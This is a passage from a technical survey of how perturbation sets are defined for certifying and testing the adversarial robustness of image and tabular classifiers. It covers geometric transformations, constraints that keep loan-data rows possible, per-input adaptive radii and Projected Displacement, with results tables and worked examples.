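where S is the permitted range, such as all angles from −30° to 30°. For rotation, this set is a curve through the space of images, and its shape depends on the picture. A uniform grey disc on a black background looks the same at every angle, so its set contains essentially one image. A disc with narrow black and white stripes changes at most of its pixels.

These curves can extend far outside the usual norm balls. A 40% brightness change moves each colour value by up to 102 levels, nearly 13 times the usual limit of 8.

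Testing many angles doesn't prove robustness at the angles in between. The exact set is also hard to compute, because a rotated pixel rarely lands on the grid. Software fills each grid position with a weighted average of nearby pixels. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a pixel of brightness 0 to one of brightness 200 gets a brightness of 50.

TSS applies randomized smoothing to the transformation's parameter or to the pixels, depending on the transformation. For rotation, it checks many angles and bounds how much the image can change between them. DeepG, an earlier method, bounds each pixel's brightness above and below by linear functions of the angle. The region between these bounds contains every rotated image, but also images that no rotation produces (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, *Certified geometric robustness*, 2026). Dividing the range of angles into smaller intervals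 tightens the bounds.

Li and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of the two methods on CIFAR-10:

| Permitted rotation | DeepG | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10° either way | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Up to 30° either way | 10.6% | 63.6% |

DeepG's certificates are certain, while Li and colleagues allowed each TSS certificate a 0.1% chance of error. Cohen and colleagues work on software that helps aircraft find the runway, and they want proofs with no chance of error. Their program, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's slow searches with formulas that run on graphics processors. It is up to 526 times as fast, so it can split the range more finely.

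Li and colleagues also certified networks on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks that searched for the most harmful parameter.

| Permitted change | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
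| Scaling, up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

TSS greatly improves robustness to blur and brightness changes. The ordinary network does about as well as the TSS network under rotation attacks, and better under scaling attacks. In these two cases, TSS adds a proof that covers every angle or scale in the range, including those the attacks didn't try.

A set containing only rotations of an image excludes a rotated copy with one slightly altered pixel. Li and colleagues therefore also certified a combination of rotation by up to 30°, brightness changes of up to 20% and any further change with an l2 norm of up to 0.05. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 30.4% for rotation alone to 26.6% for the combination. Even this set only approximates tilting a camera, which brings new scenery into the edges of the image, whereas TSS blacks out everything beyond a central circle.

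If the range of permitted edits is too wide, robustness requires the classifier to mislabel some inputs. For example, if handwritten digits may rotate by 180°, a robust classifier must give a 6 and a 9 the same label. Li and colleagues limited rotations of MNIST digits to 50° and certified 97.4% of them.

### Rows that must remain possible

A row in a table may describe a loan application, with one column for each fact about the applicant or the loan. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, studied a loan dataset in which the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

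I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attacker raises the amount to $11,000, the instalment must rise to $365.36, because a row with the new amount and the old instalment describes a loan that can't exist. The dataset has ten such relationships between columns, and 19 columns that the attacker can't change.

Rules can also depend on the original row. For example, an analyst may let an applicant's reported savings rise but not fall, so each applicant's permitted range starts at the amount originally reported.

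Categorical columns cause another problem. Software usually stores marital status as several columns, with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others, but an attack designed for images may produce 0.6 for "single" and 0.4 for "married". *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) points out that clipping each value to its legal range is enough for images, while a table mixes continuous, integer and categorical columns. AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, can repair such rows by rounding integers and setting the highest option to 1 and the rest to 0. Its overall score still gives some weight to implausible rows, so the score doesn't measure robustness over a defined set.

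Simonetto and colleagues showed how misleading an attack can be when it ignores the rules. They compared projected gradient descent, the usual attack on images, with their own search, which takes the rules into account. These are the shares of rows for which each attack succeeded against a neural network:

| Data | Attack | Changed the class | Changed it with a possible row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | Projected gradient descent | 22.20% | 0% |
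| Loan applications | Search that uses the rules | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Network traffic | Projected gradient descent | 100% | 0% |
| Network traffic | Search that uses the rules | 100% | 100% |

On the loan data, most rows appeared safe under the image attack, and the only rows it found that fooled the network were impossible ones. The second attack found possible rows that fooled the network in nearly every case.

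Many studies check only some of the rules. Of the 53 that *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed, 33 kept unchangeable columns fixed and 38 respected the type and range of each column. Only 13 did both and also respected relationships between columns.

If the perturbation set includes impossible rows, a proof may fail unnecessarily, but one that succeeds still covers every possible row in the set. Excluding possible rows is more dangerous, because the proof then doesn't cover them. This can happen when a program infers the rules from data, as *CaFA* (2025) does for relationships between columns, because a combination that never appears in the dataset may be rare rather than impossible.

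In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) certified a network that detects Twitter spammers from 31 numbers, such as an account's follower count. They proved robustness for 34.72% of 1,000 spammers with a standard norm ball of radius 0.3, and for 80.2% with a set that allows larger changes in directions in which the numbers tend to vary together.

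The network was the same both times, so the increase comes from the change of perturbation set and doesn't mean that the network became more robust. The second set is more realistic, but it reflects only average correlations. It doesn't force the ratio of followers to followed accounts to match the two counts, and a spammer who buys thousands of followers may fall outside both sets.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives a certificate that covers changes to numerical and categorical columns together. The numerical changes must stay within a given norm radius, and only a given number of categorical columns may change. The certificate applies to classifiers that average many simple rules, each using a single column.

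Suppose an attacker changes only categorical columns, the average score is 0.70, and the class changes at 0.50. If the worst possible changes to three categorical columns would lower the score by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, the worst two together lower it to 0.54 and all three lower it to 0.52, so the class stays the same in both cases. If the attacker can't change one of the columns, the analyst can leave its effect out of the sum.

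## Setting the size of the set for each input

An editing rule determines the size of the perturbation set, but a norm ball needs a chosen radius. Most research uses one radius for a whole dataset, although the distance between classes can vary greatly across the data. Varying the noise in randomized smoothing from input to input changes the radius that can be certified, not the size of the perturbation set.

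### What one radius costs

Of the ten letters in the robust-accuracy example, four are standard (60, 80, 95 and 98 g) and six are heavy (102, 104, 107, 112, 118 and 140 g). At a radius of 5 g, the set around the 98 g letter runs from 93 to 103 g and the set around the 102 g letter from 97 to 107 g. Both sets contain 100 g, and a machine can give only one answer at that weight, so it can't be right throughout both sets.

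With a cut-off of 100 g, the machine has 100% accuracy and 70% robust accuracy. Lowering the cut-off to 96 g raises robust accuracy to 80%, the most that any machine can reach on these letters, but accuracy falls to 90% because the machine now classifies the 98 g letter as heavy. A radius of 5 g is also very small for the 60 g letter, which is 42 g lighter than the lightest heavy one. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri argue more generally that a large radius reduces accuracy where classes are close together, and a small one sacrifices robustness where they are far apart.

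Accuracy and robustness can conflict completely. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates in stripes whose width equals the radius. If a classifier is right everywhere, every input lies within the radius of a decision boundary, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, which is the lowest possible.

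Networks also lose accuracy as the training radius grows. *SORA*, a fast method of adversarial training, gave these results on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, according to *SORA* (2026):

| Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.9% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% |

Increasing the radius may add little robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares a training method with a version that switches to a larger radius, such as 10/255, partway through training. With the switch, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The classes may be too close together, but the training method could also be the cause.

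### Sets that grow with the distance between classes

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri let the data determine the set. For an input x whose more likely class is A, they define V_x as the set of points that are closer to x than to any part of the data where A is not the more likely class:

V_x = {x' : d(x', x) < d(x', z) for every such z}.

For the 60 g letter, the nearest heavy letter weighs 102 g and the midpoint is 81 g, so V_x contains every weight below 81 g. For the 98 g letter it contains every weight below 100 g, and for the 140 g letter every weight above 119 g. These sets aren't balls, because a midpoint limits them on only one side.

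They pair these sets with the neighborhood preserving classifier, which assigns each point the class that is more likely in the nearest part of the data. For the ten letters, this classifier puts the cut-off at 100 g, halfway between 98 g and 102 g.

Their Theorem 4 states that this classifier loses no accuracy when it must be right over all of V_x. Every point of V_x is closer to x than to any data of the other class, so the data nearest to that point belong to x's class, and the classifier gives that class throughout V_x. Its robust accuracy over these sets therefore equals the highest ordinary accuracy any classifier can reach, which may be below 100% because inputs that look identical sometimes have different labels.

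Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state in Theorem 5 that no classifier can keep the highest possible accuracy over sets that are strictly larger than V_x at every input. They argue that a larger set must overlap the set of some input in the other class, and the classifier would have to assign both classes to any point in the overlap.

This wording is too strong, because a set can also grow on its own side of the boundary. Suppose class A contains (0, 1) and (10, 1), and class B contains (0, −1) and (10, −1). A classifier that assigns A above height 0 and B below it is correct on the entire half-plane containing each point. But V_x for (0, 1) excludes points such as (9, 0.1), which are closer to (10, −1) than to (0, 1). The half-plane is strictly larger than V_x at all four points.

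The argument does show that a set can grow across the boundary only if at least one other set shrinks. Suppose every set contains its V_x, and the set around some input in class A contains a point z that is closer to the data of class B. Let b be the input in class B nearest to z. Then z belongs to V_b, so the classifier would have to assign z to both A and B.

A classifier can still gain room at one input by losing it at another. Moving the cut-off from 100 g to 101 g gives the 98 g letter one more gram of room and the 102 g letter one less, and the machine classifies all ten letters correctly with either cut-off. The theorem doesn't determine which cut-off is better, and it doesn't cover classifiers with slightly lower accuracy but much larger sets.

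### Learning these sets from examples

V_x depends on the whole data distribution, which nobody knows, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask which learning methods approach the ideal as the number of examples grows. They use slightly smaller sets, containing only the points whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the other class, for some κ below 1. With κ = 1/2, the set for the 60 g letter runs from 18 to 74 g.

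One method they study is k-nearest-neighbour classification, which takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to an input. Its ordinary accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of training examples n grows, if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. For its robust accuracy over these sets to do the same on every distribution, k must also grow faster than log n.

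The extra neighbours matter because a single misclassified point counts as an error for every perturbation set that contains it. Suppose each label in some region has a 30% chance of being wrong. A vote of 15 neighbours is then wrong about 5% of the time, or in about 50 of 1,000 separate groups of 15 examples. The points where the vote is wrong barely lower ordinary accuracy, since a random input seldom lands on one, but many perturbation sets contain at least one. With 151 neighbours, the chance of a wrong vote is below one in a million.

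Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested two methods that weight examples by distance, using artificial data with 20% of the labels flipped. The method that met their conditions approached the 80% ceiling on accuracy over the sets. The other had good ordinary accuracy, but its accuracy over the sets fell as κ increased. They ran only three trials of 20 test points, so the experiment is a rough check of the theory.

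### The margin rate and the adaptive robust loss

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently arrived at the same nearest-class rule. They first ask when a single radius is harmless. Their margin rate Φ(r) is the share of inputs that lie within distance r of the rule's decision boundary. For the ten letters, this share is 0% at 2 g, 30% at 5 g, 50% at 10 g and 80% at 25 g.

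If Φ(r) is at most some small number e, they prove that accuracy and robustness at radius r hardly conflict:

- The nearest-class rule's robust error is at most e above the lowest possible.
- Any classifier with the lowest possible robust error has an ordinary error at most e above the lowest possible.

Both follow from one chain of inequalities. Robust error is never below ordinary error, and for the nearest-class rule it exceeds ordinary error by at most Φ(r). If the radius is slightly too large, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can disagree. For example, suppose half the inputs are at one point and half at another, and the two points have different classes and are less than r apart. The two classifiers then disagree on half of all inputs.

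Chowdhury and Urner then define a loss whose radius adapts to each input. A classifier fails at x if it misclassifies x, or if the nearest-class rule is constant on some ball around x where the classifier isn't. This test is so strict that a machine with a cut-off of 101 g fails at all six heavy letters, even though it classifies all ten letters correctly. At 140 g, the nearest-class rule is constant up to 40 g away, but the machine's output only up to 39 g.

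### Half the distance to the nearest opposite example

Chowdhury and Urner's practical version needs only labelled examples. Let ρ(x) be the distance from an example x to the nearest example with a different label. The required radius is c × ρ(x), for a constant c that the analyst chooses.

If c is at most 1/2, the requirements never conflict. Take two examples x and z with different labels, a distance D apart. Each is a candidate for the other's nearest opposite example, so ρ(x) ≤ D and ρ(z) ≤ D. If a point p lay inside both balls, the triangle inequality would give

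D ≤ d(x, p) + d(p, z) < cρ(x) + cρ(z) ≤ 2cD ≤ D,

which is impossible. Some classifier can therefore meet every requirement at once, for example by giving each ball the label of its centre. A larger c always creates an overlap, because the two closest examples with different labels are each other's nearest, and their balls then both contain the midpoint. At c = 1/2, the ball is also the largest one centred on x that fits inside V_x, if V_x is computed from the same examples.

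In the letter example, c = 1/2 gives a radius of 21 g for the 60 g letter and 2 g for the 98 g letter. The machine with a cut-off of 101 g now fails only at the 102 g letter.

Chowdhury and Urner use four points in the plane to show why a uniform radius can miss a weakness. On each side, the lower point is in class 0 and the upper point is in class 1. A classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line at height 1 labels all four correctly.

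| Point | Class | Nearest opposite example | Required radius (c = 1/2) | Distance to the line | Passes at 0.1? | Passes the adaptive test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 | yes | yes |

With a uniform radius above 0.1, the sets around the two points on the left would conflict, so 0.1 is the largest radius an analyst can require without losing accuracy. The line passes the test at this radius even though it runs needlessly close to (1, 0.9). A boundary at height 1 on the left half of the plane and 1.45 on the right half passes both tests.

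They also added random points from these balls to the training data, giving each point the label of its ball's centre. On six small real datasets, networks trained this way had the lowest ordinary error or tied for it, but they had the lowest adaptive loss on only two. The training balls used c = 2/3, so some overlapped. The loss came from ten random points per ball, which could easily miss a failure.

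### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

If all classes are far enough apart, the same radius can be used for every input without losing accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured l-infinity distances between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. The last column gives half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, which is the largest radius at which no two balls around such images overlap.

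| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest radius without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

For CIFAR-10, the usual radius of 8/255 could rise to 27/255 before balls around images of different classes overlapped. Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each point to its nearest class is correct and robust at radius r for every input, because a point within r of an image is at most r from that image's class and at least r from every other. They also trained networks on the test images themselves to see whether a network can represent such a classifier. On CIFAR-10, one reached 100.00% accuracy, and 99.99% under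 attack at the usual radius.

Networks that hadn't seen the test images did far worse. One adversarially trained network scored 83.5% on unaltered test images and 43.5% on attacked ones, although it scored over 90% on attacked training images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods and isn't inherent in the data. The theory paper *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) cites their measurements to justify a radius much smaller than the distance between classes.

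### Whether the conflict is inherent

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) reach the opposite conclusion in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*. They argue that a uniform radius of 8/255 is infeasible on CIFAR-10 because the balls of different classes overlap, and they illustrate this with a training image of a bird whose ball contains images of deer. No image of another class in the dataset is that close, so the claim concerns deer images that might turn up later. Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of attacked test images no longer show their original class. This makes it plausible that some balls contain images of other classes, but it doesn't show that a camera would ever produce them.

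*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates the unavoidable robust error at 25.0% to 32.7% for CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, and FashionMNIST. Some error is unavoidable because, as *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains, forcing a prediction to agree with its neighbours adds errors wherever the neighbours' most likely class differs. The estimate for CIFAR-10 looks too high, because the record network on RobustBench fails on only 24.7% of test images under attack at 8/255, four times the radius. Both figures can be right only if the attacks miss many failures.

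The newest theoretical work, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), shows what the disagreement depends on. It studies data that fill the whole domain, so that classes meet without a gap. If a narrow pocket of class A lies within class B, a classifier can assign the pocket to class B and misclassify its inputs, or keep the pocket and leave inputs near its edges open to attack.

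In a simple case, class A is more likely than class B by a margin of about h inside a pocket of width h. Erasing the pocket then adds an error of about h × h, while keeping it leaves a fraction of about r of the inputs open to attack, where r is the attack radius. Erasing does less harm when h is below roughly √r, so the threshold is about 0.1 for a radius of 0.01. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that in the worst case even someone who knows the distribution exactly can't avoid this loss.

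Their result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who assume gaps between the classes but acknowledge that measurements on a finite dataset can't settle whether all natural images have them. The theory also shows that requiring the highest possible accuracy is a drawback of V_x, because it means keeping every pocket, however small, which shrinks the sets of all nearby inputs.

### Reasons to keep one radius

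The alterations may be the same size everywhere, even where classes lie close together. The letter scale, for example, can be off by 5 g whatever the letter weighs. With c = 1/2, the machine with a cut-off of 100 g passes the adaptive test for all ten letters, but the scale's error can still cause wrong answers for three of them. A fixed radius counts those failures. An adaptive radius shows how much robustness is possible without losing accuracy, but an attacker may be able to make larger alterations than it covers.

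A fixed radius also makes results comparable and leaves an analyst less room to choose a test that makes a classifier look robust. With adaptive radii, the result can depend on c. In the four-point example, the horizontal line passes at three of the four points when c = 1/2 and at all four when c = 0.09. The result can also depend on the dataset. Adding examples can only shrink ρ(x), so two groups with different datasets would apply different tests to the same classifier. An analyst who uses adaptive radii should therefore publish c, the examples and the resulting radii before testing anything.

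The radius needs to be fixed only for testing. Developers can train with any radii that help, although *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* notes that methods are not usually compared using a larger training radius.

### Training with a different radius for each image

Raising the training radius for all images by 10% or 20% only marginally improves robustness at 8/255, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Balaji and colleagues instead adjust the radius of each training image separately. After a warm-up with a uniform radius, they attack each image at slightly more than its current radius. The radius grows if the network withstands this attack, stays the same if the network withstands only an attack at the current radius, and shrinks if it withstands neither.

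On CIFAR-10, the larger of their two networks rose from 86.9% to 91.3% on unaltered images, and from 44.8% to 46.5% under attack at 8/255. The smaller one gained four points on unaltered images and lost one under attack. On ImageNet, they compared their method with training at a uniform 16/255. These are the accuracies of one network under attacks that aimed for a random wrong class:

| Test radius | Uniform training radius | Radius for each image |
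|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The method helps at small radii and hurts at large ones, so choosing between the two columns requires knowing how large the attacks will be. These tests also predate AutoAttack. A related method, MMA, sets each radius to the smallest change that fools the network. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA did no better than standard adversarial training against strong attacks such as AutoAttack.

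Radii from such programs are unsuitable for testing because they shrink wherever the network fails, which would make the test easier for a weak network than for a strong one.

### Where estimated radii go wrong

A finite sample usually makes the classes look further apart than they are. If an analyst has only two letters, weighing 95 g and 140 g, half the distance between them is 22.5 g. The set around the 95 g letter then reaches 117.5 g, so a machine that meets the requirement must classify a 110 g letter as standard.

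Image datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that c = 1/2 gives every MNIST test digit a radius of at least 0.406. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within a radius of 0.4, most of the digits changed class. On CIFAR-10, c = 1/2 would give every test image a radius of at least 28/255, and perturbations of 25/255 reliably fool people. Keeping c at or below 1/2 prevents conflicts between the labels in the dataset, but it doesn't keep the true class constant inside the ball.

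Pixel distance is also only weakly related to class. When Yang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the real labels. An image's radius therefore depends mostly on how close other images are, whatever their class.

Wrong labels cause the opposite error, making radii too small. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, so ρ is zero for both copies. Yang and colleagues left out three SVHN images for such reasons, and a few from the ImageNet subset, where identical pictures were labelled "cat" and "dog". Among the letters, a 62 g letter mislabelled "heavy" would cut the radius of the 60 g letter from 21 g to 1 g.

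One remedy is to ignore the nearest few opposite examples. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) uses the distance to the (b + 1)st nearest, which tolerates b wrong labels. With b = 1, half that distance is again 21 g for the 60 g letter. But the radii for the 98 g and 102 g letters are 3 g and 3.5 g. These letters are 4 g apart, so their sets overlap and the rule no longer guarantees against conflicts.

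A new input has no label, so the analyst can't tell which examples belong to the opposite class. The analyst can use the predicted class in place of the label, but this works only if the prediction is correct. If a machine wrongly classifies a new 98 g letter as heavy, the rule halves the letter's distance to the nearest standard example instead of the nearest heavy one.

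## Setting the shape of the set for each input

Adjusting the radius of a norm ball changes its size but not its shape. Adjusting the radius therefore can't separate two changes of equal size when only one alters the true class, as in the rose-hip photograph. A set that separates them has to extend further in some directions than in others.

### Weighted norms

A weighted norm is the simplest way to do this. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, and the set allows the first to change by up to 1 and the second by up to 3. The set is then a box 2 units wide and 6 units tall. The box has the same shape around every input, as did the sets for Twitter spammers that allowed larger changes in some directions. A weighted norm, like any norm, also gives a change and its reverse the same size.

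Muthukumar and colleagues call unequal treatment of directions "anisotropy" and dependence on the input "locality", and point out that weighted norms can have the first property but not the second. A perturbation set for photographs needs both. If an analyst allows large changes near the edges of every photograph because the subject is usually in the middle, an attacker can replace a bird that sits in a corner. A change and its reverse can also need different limits. Erasing part of a handwritten 8 can produce a 3, but making the same strokes bolder leaves an 8.

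### Projected Displacement

The method that Muthukumar and colleagues propose, Projected Displacement, has both properties. Imagine moving away from x in a straight line, in a direction u of l2 length 1. The direction is unsafe if the line reaches a point in the domain whose true class differs from that of x. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the first change of class along that line. The threat of a change δ is then

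d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves along u. If δ moves the other way, ⟨δ, u⟩ is negative and u contributes 0.

Every change that alters the true class has a threat above 1. If such a change δ has length t and direction u, the true class changes before distance t along u, so g(x, u) is less than t and the threat, which is at least t/g(x, u), exceeds 1. Changes with a threat of at most 1 therefore never alter the true class, and a classifier that is always right is robust to them at every input.

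The set also leaves out some harmless changes. Suppose the true class changes at a straight line one unit to the right of x. Moving 3 units up, parallel to the line, never changes the class. But this movement covers 2.12 units along the diagonal up and to the right, and the line is 1.41 units away in that direction, so the movement's threat is 2.12/1.41 = 1.5.

### Estimating the set from labelled examples

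Nobody knows the true class of every possible image, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images. Each training image x̃ in a different class from x gives one unsafe direction, from x towards x̃. The class must change somewhere before x̃, and they estimate g as half the distance to x̃. Using the full distance would be too generous, because a point nine-tenths of the way to x̃ could then have a threat of only 0.9, although it probably looks like x̃.

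For ImageNet, the method keeps 50 images from each of the 1,000 classes, repeatedly adding the image least similar to those already chosen. Each input then has 999 × 50 = 49,950 unsafe directions, one for each image kept from the other classes. The method needs no trained network, but it has to store about 7.5 billion numbers.

A threat of at most 1 now means that, for every stored image x̃ of another class,

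⟨δ, u⟩ ≤ ½‖x̃ − x‖.

Each of these conditions defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The set is the region where all the half-spaces overlap.

For example, let x be at (0, 0), with examples of another class at (2, 0) and (0, 6). The unsafe directions are right and up, and the limit in each direction is half the distance to the example there, which gives 1 to the right and 3 up.

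| Change | l2 length | Fraction of the limit to the right | Fraction of the limit upwards | Threat | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2.5) | 2.55 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | yes |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 2.55 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 2.5 | no |
| (−0.5, −2.5) | 2.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (−100, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, if the domain allows it |

The first three changes have the same length but very different threats. The last is very long, but its threat is 0 because no examples of another class lie to the left. Only a limit on the domain can exclude it, such as requiring both numbers to lie between −5 and 5.

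A threat of 0 can therefore mean either that a direction is safe or that nobody has collected an example of another class there. Adding one at (−4, 0) sets a limit of 2 to the left, which raises the threat of (−100, 0) from 0 to 50. Adding one at (1, 1) raises the threat of (0.5, 2.5) from 0.83 to 3.

Each flat boundary lies halfway between x and a stored image, so the set is essentially Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's V_x, measured in l2 and computed from the stored images. It therefore has the weakness of any rule based on pixel distance. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and the l2 distance between the two images was 19. If every stored image of another class is at least 38 from the original photograph, which is likely for unrelated photographs of this size, the edited image is in the set and a robust classifier must label it a goldfinch.

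The flat boundaries make attacks easy to run because a program can quickly bring a change back into the set. In the example above, the change (2, 4) has a threat of 2, so halving it to (1, 2) is enough. A slower method, which repeatedly corrects the most violated condition, finds the nearest point in the set, (1, 3).

### Testing the threat on corrupted photographs

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the threat separates harmless changes from class-changing ones. They applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity to 5,000 random ImageNet validation images, and averaged the threat over the images for each of the 150 combinations. For class-changing changes, they used the difference between two validation images from different classes. They compared Projected Displacement with l-infinity, l2 and DreamSim, a neural network tuned to match people's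 judgements of similarity.

For one photograph of a lionfish, with corruptions at severity 5, many harmless corruptions were as large in l-infinity as the class-changing differences, so no l-infinity radius separated the two groups. A threshold on either Projected Displacement or DreamSim could exclude the class-changing differences and include most of the corruptions. The l2 values are rescaled, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

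| Change | l-infinity | l2 | DreamSim | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a different class | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Pixelation | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Random noise has a low threat because its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel along any fixed direction. Brightening has a higher threat, probably because it moves the whole photograph towards brighter images of other classes. With a threshold of 1, the set excludes the brighter lionfish. It also excludes the motion-blurred rose hip, although the picture still shows a rose hip. For the rose hip, the published version of *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives threats of 0.38 for the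 change in saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for the alteration that changes the class.

The experiment is an easy test of whether the set excludes changes that alter the class, because two unrelated photographs differ greatly and any stored image of another class has a threat of at least 2 by construction. The experiment doesn't include small, deliberate edits like the one that turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

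### Attacks within the new set

Muthukumar and colleagues also attacked six ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack with an l-infinity radius of 16/255, then moved each altered image into the Projected Displacement set. Their definition of the test also uses 16/255 as the threshold on the threat, which is about 0.06 and far below 1.

| Network | Robust accuracy, l-infinity only | Robust accuracy, both limits |
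|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Adding a second limit can only shrink the set, so robust accuracy can't fall, whatever the limit removes. The higher accuracies are therefore weak evidence for Muthukumar and colleagues' view that the new set excludes class-changing alterations. They also acknowledge that an attack designed for the smaller set might succeed more often than theirs, which searched the larger set first. The change in ranking is more informative, since XCiT-L12 is last under the l-infinity limit alone but ahead of ViT-S-ConvStem under both limits.

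They also tried two variants. One counts only changes to the main object, which another network outlines. In their example, this reduces the threat of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raises that of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. The other assigns a higher threat to changes towards similar classes, so it requires less robustness between an English foxhound and an Irish wolfhound than between a foxhound and a fire engine. Robust accuracy under either variant was within one percentage point of that under the original method.

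These results all come from attacks, and Muthukumar and colleagues don't prove robustness over their sets. Flat boundaries suit programs that work with linear conditions, but proving robustness over a set that allows heavy noise in every pixel is much harder than proving it over a small ball. Certificate sets can also have flat sides or elliptical shapes, but those shapes come from the proof, not from the analyst's requirement.

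### Sets based on perceptual distance

Another approach is to measure changes in the internal signals of a neural network instead of in pixels. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a distance called LPIPS. A network processes both images, and a program collects the signals from several layers, rescales them and joins them into one long list, φ(x). The perturbation set is

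U(x) = {x' : ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε}.

For small δ, φ(x + δ) − φ(x) is approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of gradients of φ at x. The set is therefore roughly a stretched ball, and the stretching varies from image to image because J does.

To check whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one altered by an attack, for a second each, and asked whether the two were the same or different. The study used seven kinds of attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance for an attack, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. This supports LPIPS as a measure of how visible a kind of attack is on average, but doesn't show that it is accurate for each image.

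The analyst must also choose the network used to measure the distance. If this is the classifier under test, each classifier defines its own set, and the set changes during training. Using a fixed separate network, such as AlexNet, makes results comparable across classifiers.

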